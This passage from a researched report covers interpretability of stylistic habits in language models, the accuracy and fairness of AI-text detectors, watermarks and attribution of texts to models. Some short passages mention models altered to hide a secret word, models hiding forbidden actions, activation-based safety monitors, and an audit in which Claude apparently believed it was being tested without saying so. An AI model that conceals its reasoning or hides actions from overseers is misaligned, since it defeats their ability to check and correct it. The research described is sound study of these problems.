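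A feature's label may still be a poor guide to what the feature does. One Qwen feature was labelled "AI self-disclaimer", based on the passages where it was most active. Without intervention, 87.5% of Qwen's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen strengthened the feature, the disclaimers disappeared at the highest strength. At half that strength, Qwen wrote like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. The result was cleaner in Gemma 2 2B, where steering a similar feature replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we".

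In another experiment, suppressing any one of three Qwen features left recipes intact, but suppressing all three together filled the recipes with placeholder text. Several features could likewise produce a stylistic tic together, and testing them one at a time would not reveal this.

A feature can separate human from machine text without representing anything about style. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes one that did so with an AUC of 0.82, meaning that it would rank a random machine text above a random human one 82% of the time. The feature was active mainly on punctuation, and in that collection the machine texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

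Lamsiyah and colleagues, whose survey covers 138 studies of sparse autoencoders, set out how much evidence a claim about a mechanism needs:

| Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|
| The feature is active when the behaviour occurs | Weak |
| Changing the feature has the predicted effect on the behaviour | Moderate |
| The effect also survives tests of changed meanings, autoencoder error and alternative pathways | Stronger |

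By this standard, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's suppression of a habit is moderate evidence. The survey also discusses research in which trained models and models with random parameters scored similarly, at least in some settings, on measures of how interpretable their features are. Convincing feature labels may therefore reveal little about what a model has learned.

The most optimistic reply is Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which suggests that researchers may not need autoencoders at all. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that individual neurons in an early image model seemed incoherent mainly because of its architecture and weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also thinks researchers can now understand most neurons in language models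 with up to trillions of parameters, but presents the whole argument as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, researchers would still need causal tests to learn what a neuron does, as well as when it is active. Shilov and colleagues, all also affiliated with Goodfire, provide such tests for groups of neurons.

### Effects that vary between inputs

A component can have a clear average effect without explaining a particular sentence. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied steering vectors, which researchers use much as Diallo and colleagues used their style vectors. Each vector is the average difference in activations between paired examples with and without a behaviour. A vector may work well on average but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs.

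Suppose two pairs give the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). Their average, (1, 0), represents both well, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to each. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is still (1, 0), but it represents them badly, with a cosine similarity of only 0.32 to each.

Braun tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour were further apart along the vector. Braun concludes that one straight line is too simple to describe some behaviours. Vectors made from different kinds of prompt pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so more than one vector can steer the same behaviour.

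Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found autoencoder features similarly fragile. They repeated some of Anthropic's best-known demonstrations on Llama 3.1 with public tools. They could extract features and steer the model with them, but the results depended on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context. They also had trouble distinguishing features with similar themes.

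Encouragingly, researchers can measure the agreement and separation described in Braun's thesis before they steer anything. For negative parallelism, they could compare activations just before "not" in many pairs of sentences and check whether the differences point the same way in speeches, essays and casual advice. If the directions vary between these genres, the habit may have several mechanisms. None of Braun's datasets concerned writing style, so we don't know how well these measures would work for a stylistic tic.

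### Comparing models before and after training

Even a reliable mechanism would leave open what training did to produce it. A crosscoder can help by describing two models with one shared list of features. It is a sparse autoencoder that reads both models' activations and turns them into a single list z, from which it rebuilds each model's activations separately:

base activations ≈ W_base z
fine-tuned activations ≈ W_ft z

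Each feature i has one vector for rebuilding the base model, d_base, and another for the fine-tuned model, d_ft. Researchers compare their lengths:

R_i = ‖d_base‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_ft‖)

An R near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, and an R near 0 means that it belongs mostly to the fine-tuned model. If the two lengths were 1 and 9, R would be 0.1. Features with a low R would be natural candidates for habits that post-training added.

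According to Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, an ordinary crosscoder tends to miss small changes. Its training rewards it for rebuilding activations accurately, and a rare difference between the models contributes little to the total error. A tic that appears once every few pages could easily be such a difference. Their version therefore adds a penalty for failing to reproduce the difference itself,

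‖(b − a) − (W_ft − W_base) z‖²

where a and b are activations from the base and fine-tuned models. It also reserves some features for this purpose.

Kassem and colleagues tested the new crosscoder on ten models that researchers had deliberately altered. Some had learned false facts, and others had learned to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. The new crosscoder found features that could strengthen or weaken the altered behaviours, while existing crosscoders found none with comparable effects. A method that doesn't use an autoencoder did about as well as the new crosscoder. These tests are useful because the researchers knew what the training had changed, but commercial post-training changes many things at once, which makes it harder to recognise the feature that matters.

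Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved some of the crosscoder's features for each model in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. When they compared Qwen3-8B with Llama 3.1 8B, they found a Qwen feature for alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Steering either feature changed that model's answers. In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, their crosscoder found more of the concepts unique to one model than existing crosscoders did, but it generally produced more false positives too. A researcher using it to compare the styles of two assistants would need to rule out these false positives.

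Neither study looked for a writing habit. Both compared finished models, which can show that a feature changed but not which training examples or rewards changed it. Researchers could narrow down the possible causes by comparing OLMo's public checkpoints, but they would still have to retrain the model to establish the cause.

### Closed models and changing priorities

Most of this work uses fairly small open models, while the assistants that people read most are closed. Outsiders can collect text from ChatGPT or Claude, but they can't record the models' activations, compare their checkpoints or inspect the rewards used in training. Juzek and Ward call developers' lack of transparency worrying because language technology influences how people use language around the world. Results from open models may carry over to closed ones, but outsiders can't check. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty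 of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) makes this point about Goodfire's claims that neurons are easy to interpret, but expects at least some of the work to transfer.

Developers can inspect their own models, but explaining them completely has become less of a priority. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how neural networks work, but has moved over the past year towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Among Lindsey's reasons are that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, some have behaved badly enough to need investigation, and the company needs to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team described a similar move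 away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

Lindsey reports that complete explanations have proved difficult, while translating a model's activations into text has been easier. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such translations, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The new priorities include finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. However, Lindsey's examples are attacks on real computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions, so a stylistic habit such as overusing "not just" is unlikely to be a high priority.

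Translating activations into text could still help explain style. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and a second copy to rebuild the vector from that description. Both copies received a higher reward when the rebuilt vector was more accurate. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where Claude appeared to believe it was being tested but didn't say so.

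Someone could apply the same method just after "The garden was" and check whether the description mentions a coming contrast. That would suggest the model had prepared the second half of the sentence. It wouldn't show that this preparation caused the model to output "not", because the activation may contain information that has no effect on the next word, as with Anthropic's two "green" features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released versions for popular open models, so outsiders can try this without access to Claude.

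### What a full explanation of one tic would contain

A full explanation of negative parallelism would first have to identify which part of the pattern has become more common. One way to break down its rate is

rate = n × P("not") × P(contrast | "not")

where n is the number of places per 1,000 words where the pattern could start, P("not") is the chance that the writer negates something there, and the last term is the chance that a contrast follows. Suppose people have 40 such places per 1,000 words, write "not" in 5% of them and complete the contrast in 20% of those cases. Their rate is 0.4 per 1,000 words. If a model has the same number of places but probabilities of 15% and 60%, its rate is 3.6. A circuit that fully explained the model's extra uses of "not" would account for a threefold increase, when the total increase is ninefold.

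The explanation would then need three kinds of evidence:

1. **The components involved.** Researchers would have to identify what raises the probability of "not" and what produces the contrast afterwards, in many kinds of text.
2. **Interventions on those components.** Weakening them should bring the pattern down to the human rate on new prompts without affecting fluency or ordinary negation, as in "The shop is not open". Adding their effect to the base model should make the pattern more common there.
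3. **Their history in training.** Comparing checkpoints should show when the components began to produce the habit, and retraining without particular examples or rewards should show what caused the change.

OpenAI's goblin inquiry found part of how training produced one verbal tic but didn't identify a mechanism inside the model. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found features that help sustain a narrow vocabulary but didn't trace how training produced those features.

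## Whether a detector can be trusted without an explanation

A detector can work well even if nobody knows why models write as they do, or why the detector gave a particular text a high score. People disagree about whether that is good enough when a high score may lead to an accusation of cheating.

One side holds that measured accuracy is enough to decide how far to trust a detector. Its mistakes can be counted by running it on texts of known origin, and if it wrongly flags one human text in a thousand, explaining why it works wouldn't lower that rate. The usual alternative is a person's own judgement, which is also hard to inspect and often worse. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) had five admissions officers judge up to 100 application essays each, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. Given one essay of each kind,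 the officers would have picked out the AI-written one about 70% of the time, if GPTZero's labels are right. Their office didn't use a detector, but they still gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after adjustment for quality.

The other side holds that people should be able to inspect and answer the grounds for a verdict on them. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, draws on a decade of building plagiarism-detection tools. A hearing can check the source and date of a copied paragraph, but a detector supplies only a number. A low average error rate is little help to a student who says they were wrongly flagged, and it doesn't show whether the detector relies on something irrelevant, such as formatting.

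Courts may ask for reasons too. In January 2026 a New York court annulled Adelphi University's finding that a student had used AI to plagiarise. Newsday reports that the judge called the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason". According to the law firm LCW, the same administrator made the original decision and handled the appeal. The ruling concerned the university's reasons and procedures, so it doesn't settle how accurate detectors are.

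### What independent tests have found

Detector companies report low false positive rates. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives a rate of 0.004% on academic essays, or one in 25,000, and quotes 0.51% from a white paper by its competitor Turnitin. Brian Jabarian, an economist at the University of Chicago, says in Chicago Booth Review's *Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?* that customers can't check such claims without running their own benchmark.

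Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, ran one with 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels and restaurant reviews. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 older passages by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, included 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used 200 human texts from a public benchmark. Isley and colleagues checked two detectors on admissions essays from 2020 to 2022, the last of them due one day after ChatGPT's release. These are the false positive rates:

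| Test | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, range over six genres | 0–0.75% | 0–2.4% | 0–2.2% |
| Epoch AI | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Karr and colleagues | 0% | 0% | – |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 0% | 0% | – |
| Isley and colleagues, per essay, range over three years | 0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% | – |

Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's best threshold using the same passages they tested it on, which inflates the results. But Pangram also did very well on longer passages at fixed thresholds. An older open-source detector in the same test wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on the genre, so it makes little sense to ask whether AI detectors in general are reliable. Even a good detector can do worse in some genres. In Epoch AI's test, 16 of Originality.ai's 19 errors were in fiction. An error rate measured in English also may not apply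 to other languages. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports a rate of 8% for Originality.ai on Arabic articles.

The strength of a 0% result also depends on how many texts the researchers tested. If a detector makes no mistakes on n independent texts, its true error rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That is 0.6% for Epoch AI's 495 passages and 1.5% for the 200 in *Synthetic Sources?*. Confirming Pangram's figure of 0.004% would take about 75,000 human essays with no errors.

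The admissions essays suggest that the company's figure is too low, at least for short personal essays. Pangram flagged at least one essay from about 0.3% of applicants in the years before ChatGPT. With five essays per applicant, that is at least 0.06% of essays, which is still very low but 15 times the company's rate.

Detectors have a reputation for treating non-native writers unfairly. Goldbach cites a test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. However, Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who submitted English test scores. This result is more relevant to the detectors they used, but it comes from applicants to one selective master's programme.

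### From an error rate to an accusation

A low false positive rate can still lead to many false accusations. In this example all the numbers are invented. A university checks 10,000 essays, of which a machine wrote 1,000. Its detector catches 90% of the machine-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones:

| Essays | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 machine-written | 900 | 100 |
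| 9,000 human-written | 90 | 8,910 |

Of the 990 students whose essays the detector flags, 90 wrote their own work, or one in eleven. In general, the share of flags that are wrong is

(1 − m)f / [(1 − m)f + md]

where m is the share of essays that a machine wrote, f is the false positive rate and d is the share of machine-written essays that the detector catches. If a machine wrote only 100 of the 10,000 essays, the same detector would flag 90 of them and 99 human essays, so most of the accusations would be false.

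A better detector would help. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, only 9 of the 909 flags in the first case would be wrong. But the university would still need to know m to interpret a flag, and m may differ a great deal between a take-home essay and one that students write under supervision.

Washington State University ran 148,547 pieces of work through Turnitin in autumn 2024. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026), its vice provost calculates that a false positive rate of 1% would mean up to about 1,485 false flags. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the university's hearings about AI use ended without a finding against the student because the detector was the only evidence. Turnitin itself warns customers not to use its score as the sole basis for action against a student, according to Dataconomy.

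A person's risk of being wrongly flagged also grows with the number of texts they submit. In Isley and colleagues' data, GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of essays each year, but 0.5% to 1.4% of applicants, because each applicant had submitted several essays.

Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution decide what rate of false accusations it can tolerate, then set the detector's threshold to stay below that cap. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram was the only detector they tested that still caught machine text reliably. This is a sensible way to choose a detector, but it gives an individual student who is accused no explanation to contest.

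### Texts with two authors

Accuracy tests usually treat each text as written entirely by a person or entirely by a machine. Karr and colleagues had a Gemini model rewrite human abstracts to improve the prose. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and GPTZero flagged 38%. The instructions asked for at least some changes and didn't limit them to grammar, so this was more than proofreading, but the ideas still came from the human authors. A detector may correctly identify text in which a model chose much of the wording, but a university would be wrong to take this as proof that the student didn't do the work.

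Some detectors have a "mixed" category for such cases, but it is less reliable. When Isley and colleagues also counted Pangram's "mixed" verdicts, the share of pre-ChatGPT applicants with a flagged essay rose from under 1% to between 6% and 12%. A rule that permits light editing but forbids drafting therefore relies on the distinction detectors are worst at making. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) makes the same point about conference reviewing.

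Good detectors can also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares two detectors on 1,000 articles, 500 that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group human and 10 of the second group AI. GPTZero may miss more machine text than Pangram does, but the two scores alone can't show which detector is right about a given article. Rewriting can defeat detectors too, so a low score is weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

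### A detector with readable features

Dugan and colleagues, whose findings about HTML code and software licences came up earlier, have tried to provide the grounds that commercial detectors lack. In October 2026 they described how to turn an opaque detector into one that lists its reasons in words:

1. They trained Gemma-2-2B to distinguish human from machine text on about 610,000 documents, from a collection that covers 41 language models.
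2. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at four of its layers.
3. A Gemini model labelled each feature in at most 20 words and then, using only the label, predicted how active the feature would be in 50 passages. The correlation between the predictions and the real activations is the label's fidelity score. Dugan and colleagues discarded features below a threshold, usually 0.7.
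4. They trained a simple classifier on the features that remained.

The classifier is a logistic regression,

P(machine) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ β_i h_i))

where h_i is the highest activation of feature i anywhere in the text and β_i is its weight. Each product β_i h_i is that feature's contribution to the verdict, so an examiner can list the largest ones with their labels. In a version for peer reviews, the word "potential" raised the log-odds of machine authorship by 0.515 on average, and "I" at the start of a sentence lowered them by 0.919. Together, two such average effects would multiply the odds by exp(0.515 − 0.919), or about 0.67.

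Dugan and colleagues compared this detector with the trained Gemma model and with a stylometric classifier, which uses over 930 countable features of grammar, punctuation and function words. They also built versions from an ordinary Gemma that had never learned to detect anything. These are the shares of machine texts that each one caught at a false positive rate of 5%:

| Detector | Texts like the training data | New texts, COLING | New texts, RAID |
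|---|---|---|---|
| Stylometric classifier | 36.2% | 33.6% | 43.6% |
| Trained Gemma, opaque | 98.9% | 53.2% | 74.9% |
| Trained Gemma, readable features | 96.7% | 49.1% | 64.5% |
| Ordinary Gemma, readable features | 75.5% | 61.3% | 78.6% |
| Ordinary Gemma, readable features, autoencoders adapted to the task | 81.4% | 89.2% | 84.4% |

The readable version of the trained detector is nearly as good as the original on familiar texts but does worse on new ones, where the original also performs poorly. Ordinary Gemma with adapted autoencoders gives the best results on new texts. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a readable detector, but it doesn't explain the opaque original, because it uses a different model's features.

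All these figures allow a false positive rate ten times Jabarian and Imas's cap. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram and GPTZero caught at least 99% of machine texts written from simple prompts without flagging any human passage. The tests used different texts, so the comparison is rough, but a university that chose a readable detector today would probably have to accept more mistakes.

### Whether the labels are true

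A readable reason is useful only if it describes what affected the detector's verdict. To test this, Dugan and colleagues took 500 human and 500 machine texts from each of two collections. For each active feature, they gave Gemini the feature's label and asked it to rewrite the text to remove only what the label described. They then compared the change in the detector's output with the feature's calculated contribution.

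The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.36 to 0.62 on the general collection and from 0.69 to 0.81 on peer reviews. Filtering by fidelity score raised it from 0.54 to 0.62 for the trained detector on the general collection. The labels are therefore informative, but they aren't reliable enough to use without checking. In the version that did best on new texts, about one feature in five on the general collection had the opposite effect from the one its contribution implied. Some of the mismatch may come from the test itself, since the rewriting also changed features it was meant to leave alone.

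Dugan and colleagues also acknowledge that labels tend to be too broad. Suppose a feature activates on "Tom" only when it follows "Hello", and every "Tom" in the data does follow "Hello". The label would probably be "the name Tom", and its fidelity score would be perfect. In an informal check, about half the labels they examined matched their features almost exactly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. A student could therefore receive a reason that sounds precise but is wrong. They tested only Gemma, so other models may give different results.

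### When formatting is a fair clue

The strongest argument for readable features is what they revealed about peer reviews. Dugan and colleagues trained detectors on a public collection that pairs 106,413 human reviews for two machine-learning conferences with machine-written ones. Almost all the detectors, including the stylometric classifier, scored close to 100%. Judged on accuracy alone, they would give no reason to look further.

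Dugan and colleagues suspected that the task was too easy and listed the features. One feature, for double colons after bold section headings, occurred in 11 human reviews and over 54,000 by GPT-4o. Another, for an opening square bracket in lists, occurred in 7 human reviews and over 22,000 by Llama. Other features were closer to what people usually mean by style. One was the use of "seem" or "seems" to give an opinion, which appeared in nearly 60,000 human reviews and 1,133 by GPT-4o.

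A double colon could be a real habit of GPT-4o, but it could also come from the prompt that requested the reviews or from the way someone prepared the files. In either of the last two cases, the detector would fail on reviews from a different prompt, and it could wrongly flag a person who used the same template. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which described a detector feature that depended on final full stops, recommended removing all such formatting features. Dugan and colleagues are less strict and think there is a good case for keeping a quirk that consistently appears in machine text across contexts.

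That test seems right if it also covers human writers. A formatting habit is fair evidence if it persists when the prompt and the software change, and if people writing in the same setting rarely have it. The double colon hasn't passed either part, because the counts come from a single collection. The em dash fails the second part for many individuals because they use it themselves. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, the journalist Alex Mahadevan describes having always used em dashes and now worrying that readers will take them for a sign of AI.

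### Why a signature goes out of date

A detector learns from past examples, so it may become less accurate as models change. Companies have managed this by retraining their detectors, without needing a theory of style. Epoch AI's test included recent models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the three detectors missed at most 2 of 297 texts when the prompts were simple. Jabarian and Imas still expect results like theirs to go out of date, and they call for regular public audits, similar to stress tests for banks.

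Developers can retrain a detector only after someone has collected the new model's output. Knowing the cause of a habit could give earlier warning that the habit will change. For example, someone who knew that OpenAI had removed the reward for mentioning goblins would expect the word to become a weaker clue in later models, which they could not predict just by counting goblins in earlier output. Detectors can also fail on unfamiliar kinds of model, and some mistake most base-model text for human writing.

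Human writing is changing as well. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, the complexity of writing varied less from text to text in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts. The estimated share of AI text helped predict this decline in variation on Reddit and in the abstracts, but not in the news. The abstracts had already been growing more alike before ChatGPT.

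In a controlled test, Sourati and colleagues had three models polish texts from before ChatGPT. The variation in complexity fell by 21% to 50%, while the meaning stayed nearly the same. This shows how editing with a model makes writers' styles more alike. It doesn't show that people who avoid the models have changed how they write, since the Reddit stories and other texts include an unknown amount of machine writing.

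Speech is better evidence for that. The Reuters Institute article describes research finding that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common in conversational podcasts and academic talks. Morteza Dehghani, who oversaw Sourati and colleagues' study, tells Axios (*AI is changing how we write and speak*, 2026) that even people who don't use the models are starting to write more like them. Juzek cautions in the Reuters Institute article that the cause is hard to prove, because the language may already have been changing in that direction.

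If people now write more like machines, measured accuracy is a weaker reason to trust a detector. Most tests of false positives use writing from before ChatGPT, because that is the only large body of text that is almost certainly human. Those tests would then understate today's false positive rate, and researchers can't easily repeat them on recent text. In a study by Karr and colleagues, Pangram flagged none of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015 but 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025, with rates of 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. Theologians may use AI more than chemists do, or their prose may look more like a model's. Across the recent abstracts and their rewritten versions, texts with more long words and academic vocabulary scored higher, but researchers can't distinguish between these explanations from the scores alone.

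### Judging one text and counting thousands

Errors that are serious for an individual can matter much less in a count. In the invented example, the detector flagged 990 of 10,000 essays, or 9.9%. If its error rates are known, the true share of machine-written essays is

m = (flagged share − f) / (d − f) = (0.099 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.10

The correction gives the correct figure of 10%, but it doesn't show which 90 students the detector wrongly flagged. A clue that is useless for judging one text can still reveal a change across thousands of texts.

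Czuma's *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, for example, covers 69,632 preprints on the medical server medRxiv. The share with an em dash in the discussion section rose from 4.23% before ChatGPT's release to 11.58% afterwards, an increase of 7.35 percentage points, plus or minus about 0.4. To check whether dashes were already spreading, Czuma split the pre-release period in two and found almost no change between the halves.

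If the old rate had continued, over a third of the later papers with an em dash (4.23/11.58) would have contained one anyway. Most of the papers had no em dash, and a model could have helped write any of those. Czuma says the dash can't show whether AI produced a given manuscript.

Researchers can use a similar surplus to estimate how many texts a model has touched. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, studied 398,296 Korean abstracts. From the trend before ChatGPT, Lee expected the verb *sisahada* ("suggest") to appear in 5.3% of abstracts in 2026, but it appeared in 21.4%. If only abstracts that a model had drafted or edited account for the difference, there must be at least

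21.4% − 5.3% = 16.1%

of them. This is a minimum, because a model can process an abstract without using that verb. With a whole set of words, chosen in half of the journals and counted in the other half, the minimum was 7.8% in 2024, 20.6% in 2025 and 33.0% in 2026. When Lee treated earlier years as if ChatGPT had already appeared, the method found a surplus of at most 2.9 points.

The level is less certain than the trend. Another method gave 72.1% for 2026, and when Lee kept only words that three language models all classified as style rather than subject matter, the minimum fell from 33.0% to 14.7%. Authors may also have picked up the words from reading, so part of the surplus could come from people writing unaided. The favoured words also change over time. A Korean model released in late 2024 used the words that peaked that year, but a different set was more prominent by 2026. A fixed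 word list would therefore miss some of the newer machine writing, even in a count across thousands of texts.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a different kind of evidence, because it requires no theory of style. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding words divide the vocabulary in half at each step, and the decoder slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count how many tokens come from the favoured halves. In text written without the key, about half should. If g of T tokens do, the count lies

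z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

standard deviations above what chance would produce. For 140 of 200 tokens, z is about 5.7, which would happen by chance less than once in 100 million texts if the tokens were independent. The false positive rate therefore follows mainly from the design, and it doesn't rise as people start to write more like models. The method works only if the developer added a watermark, and rewriting can weaken it. A text without one could come from a person or from any model that doesn't use watermarks. A clear match is also evidence of which developer's system produced the text, which an ordinary detector's score doesn't provide.

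## Whether a text can be traced to a particular model

Most texts have no watermark, so identifying which model wrote one depends on recognising the model's usual writing habits. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this under controlled conditions by giving the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and collecting 11,000 answers from each. A classifier trained on 10,000 answers per model identified the right model for 97.1% of the remaining answers, compared with 20% for guessing.

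Much of what identifies a model is its choice of words. Sun and colleagues found that ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "such as", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". When they removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words, a classifier trained on the shuffled answers still scored 88.9%. Shuffling the letters instead lowered the score to 39.1%. A classifier that saw only formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text, scored 73.1%.

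Some of these preferences are easy to see without a classifier. In Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style*, a linguist compares hundreds of short texts about diabetes by ChatGPT and Gemini. ChatGPT wrote "glucose" more than twice as often as "sugar", and Gemini did the opposite. On a standard measure of distance between authors, a sample of ChatGPT's texts scored 0.92 against ChatGPT's collection and 1.49 against Gemini's. The first figure is artificially low because the sample was part of the collection.

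Sun and colleagues also had another model rewrite the answers. Classifiers scored 91.4% on paraphrases, 91.8% on Chinese translations and 58.1% on one-paragraph summaries, so the models differ in what they include as well as in how they phrase it. But each classifier had trained on texts rewritten in the same way, and an investigator often won't know whether or how a text has been rewritten. In *FDLLM*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) treated rewriting as an attack on a classifier for 20 models. The classifier's score fell by 27.3% after polishing and 54.5% after translation.

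Sun and colleagues also found that four small base models were nearly as easy to tell apart as their post-trained versions. A classifier identified the base models with 87.3% accuracy and the post-trained versions with 96.3%, where chance was 25%. Base models therefore have signatures of their own, even though detectors mostly classify their output as human writing. Sun and colleagues found that the decoding method made little difference. A classifier identified which of five temperatures Llama 3.1 8B had used only 37.9% of the time, where chance was 20%.

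### Closely related models and disguised texts

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, tested how much of the signal survives as the clues disappear. They used 799 prompts and models from eight families, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. These are the accuracies for three sets of features:

| Version of the text | Layout, punctuation and length | Words and letter sequences | All features |
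|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4% | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| Opening and closing words removed | 48.8% | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Formatting removed as well | 41.9% | 72.5% | 71.9% |
| Capitals, punctuation and symbols removed as well | 25.6% | 67.8% | 67.0% |
| Paraphrased in full | 48.1% | 68.2% | 71.9% |
| Paraphrased, then stripped of all the above | 23.1% | 53.9% | 55.9% |

The starting figure is lower than Sun and colleagues' 97.1%, probably because there were more candidates, far fewer texts to learn from and a simpler classifier. The decline is more informative, because it shows that cleaning up the text removes nearly all the layout habits but much less of the distinctive word choice. The classifier still identifies the right model more than half the time from the last version, which has lost its punctuation and most of its original wording.

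Accuracy depends heavily on the length of the text. With 50 words of the fully disguised text, accuracy was about 22% for the beginning or middle of an answer and 27% for the end. The task matters even more. On original texts from prompts the classifier had not trained on, accuracy was 95.3% for arguments and advice but only 35.9% when the prompt asked a model to rewrite a given passage. A given passage leaves the model fewer choices, so a model asked to polish someone's essay has little room to leave a recognisable trace.

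Modarres and colleagues also tested their classifier on pairs of models related by distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". The classifier distinguished student from teacher 74.6% of the time for a Llama pair, 77.9% for a Gemma pair and 99.6% for a Mistral pair. Guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

For a still finer test, they trained small add-ons, known as LoRA adapters, for two base versions of the comparison, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. Each adapter learned from 1,200 mathematics problems. The adapted model's parameters are

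W_α = W_0 + α ΔW

where W_0 is the original model, ΔW is what the adapter learned and α sets its strength from 0 to 1. Using word features and averaging over all strengths, the classifier told adapted Llama from the original 60.2% of the time and adapted Qwen from the original 70.5% of the time. Between one strength and the next, it managed only 51.5% and 56.5%. A small amount of training on mathematics can evidently leave a faint trace in answers about other things, but identifying the exact variant is close to guesswork.

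### Differences with no interesting cause

Each model's signature may reflect its training text and its raters. To examine this, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained base models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. They had the models continue the first 50 characters of web pages, then tested whether a classifier could identify which model had produced each text. For comparison, they repeated the test with six public base models from different developers.

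Accuracy is hard to compare when the number of candidates varies, so the last column here rescales it as (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), which puts guessing at 0% and perfection at 100%:

| What differed between the models | Candidates | Accuracy | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, training text and much else | 6 | 85.0% | 82% |
| Size (0.5, 1 or 3 billion parameters) | 3 | 55.6% | 33% |
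| Learning rate (how large each training step is) | 3 | 49.4% | 24% |
| Random seed | 3 | 46.1% | 19% |
| Weight decay (how strongly training keeps parameters small) | 3 | 43.0% | 15% |
| Starting parameters only | 3 | 39.9% | 10% |

The random seed is an arbitrary number that determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training text. If changing the seed changes how often a model uses certain words, part of the model's signature has no cause that a reader would find meaningful. Someone could then trace every document and rating used to train a model and still be unable to explain why it differs slightly from one trained on the same data with a different seed.

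It is uncertain how large this part is in a commercial model. The effect of seeds is small compared with the differences between developers' models, and it faded when Suzuki and colleagues extended training to a trillion tokens. But it also appeared after fine-tuning. Three copies of one model that saw the same example answers in different orders could be told apart 40.3% of the time, so post-training can also add accidental differences.

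Accidents of this kind are a poor explanation for the tics that many assistants share, because they should push different models in different directions. They matter more for attribution, since a classifier will use any regularity that improves its accuracy. Because of these accidents, two models trained on exactly the same text can have different signatures.

### When the true source is not on the list

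All these experiments give the classifier a closed list of candidates that includes the right answer. In practice the writer could be any of hundreds of models, some of them private. A typical classifier then still names someone, because it divides all the probability among the candidates it knows:

P(k | text) = π_k p(text | k) / Σ_j π_j p(text | j)

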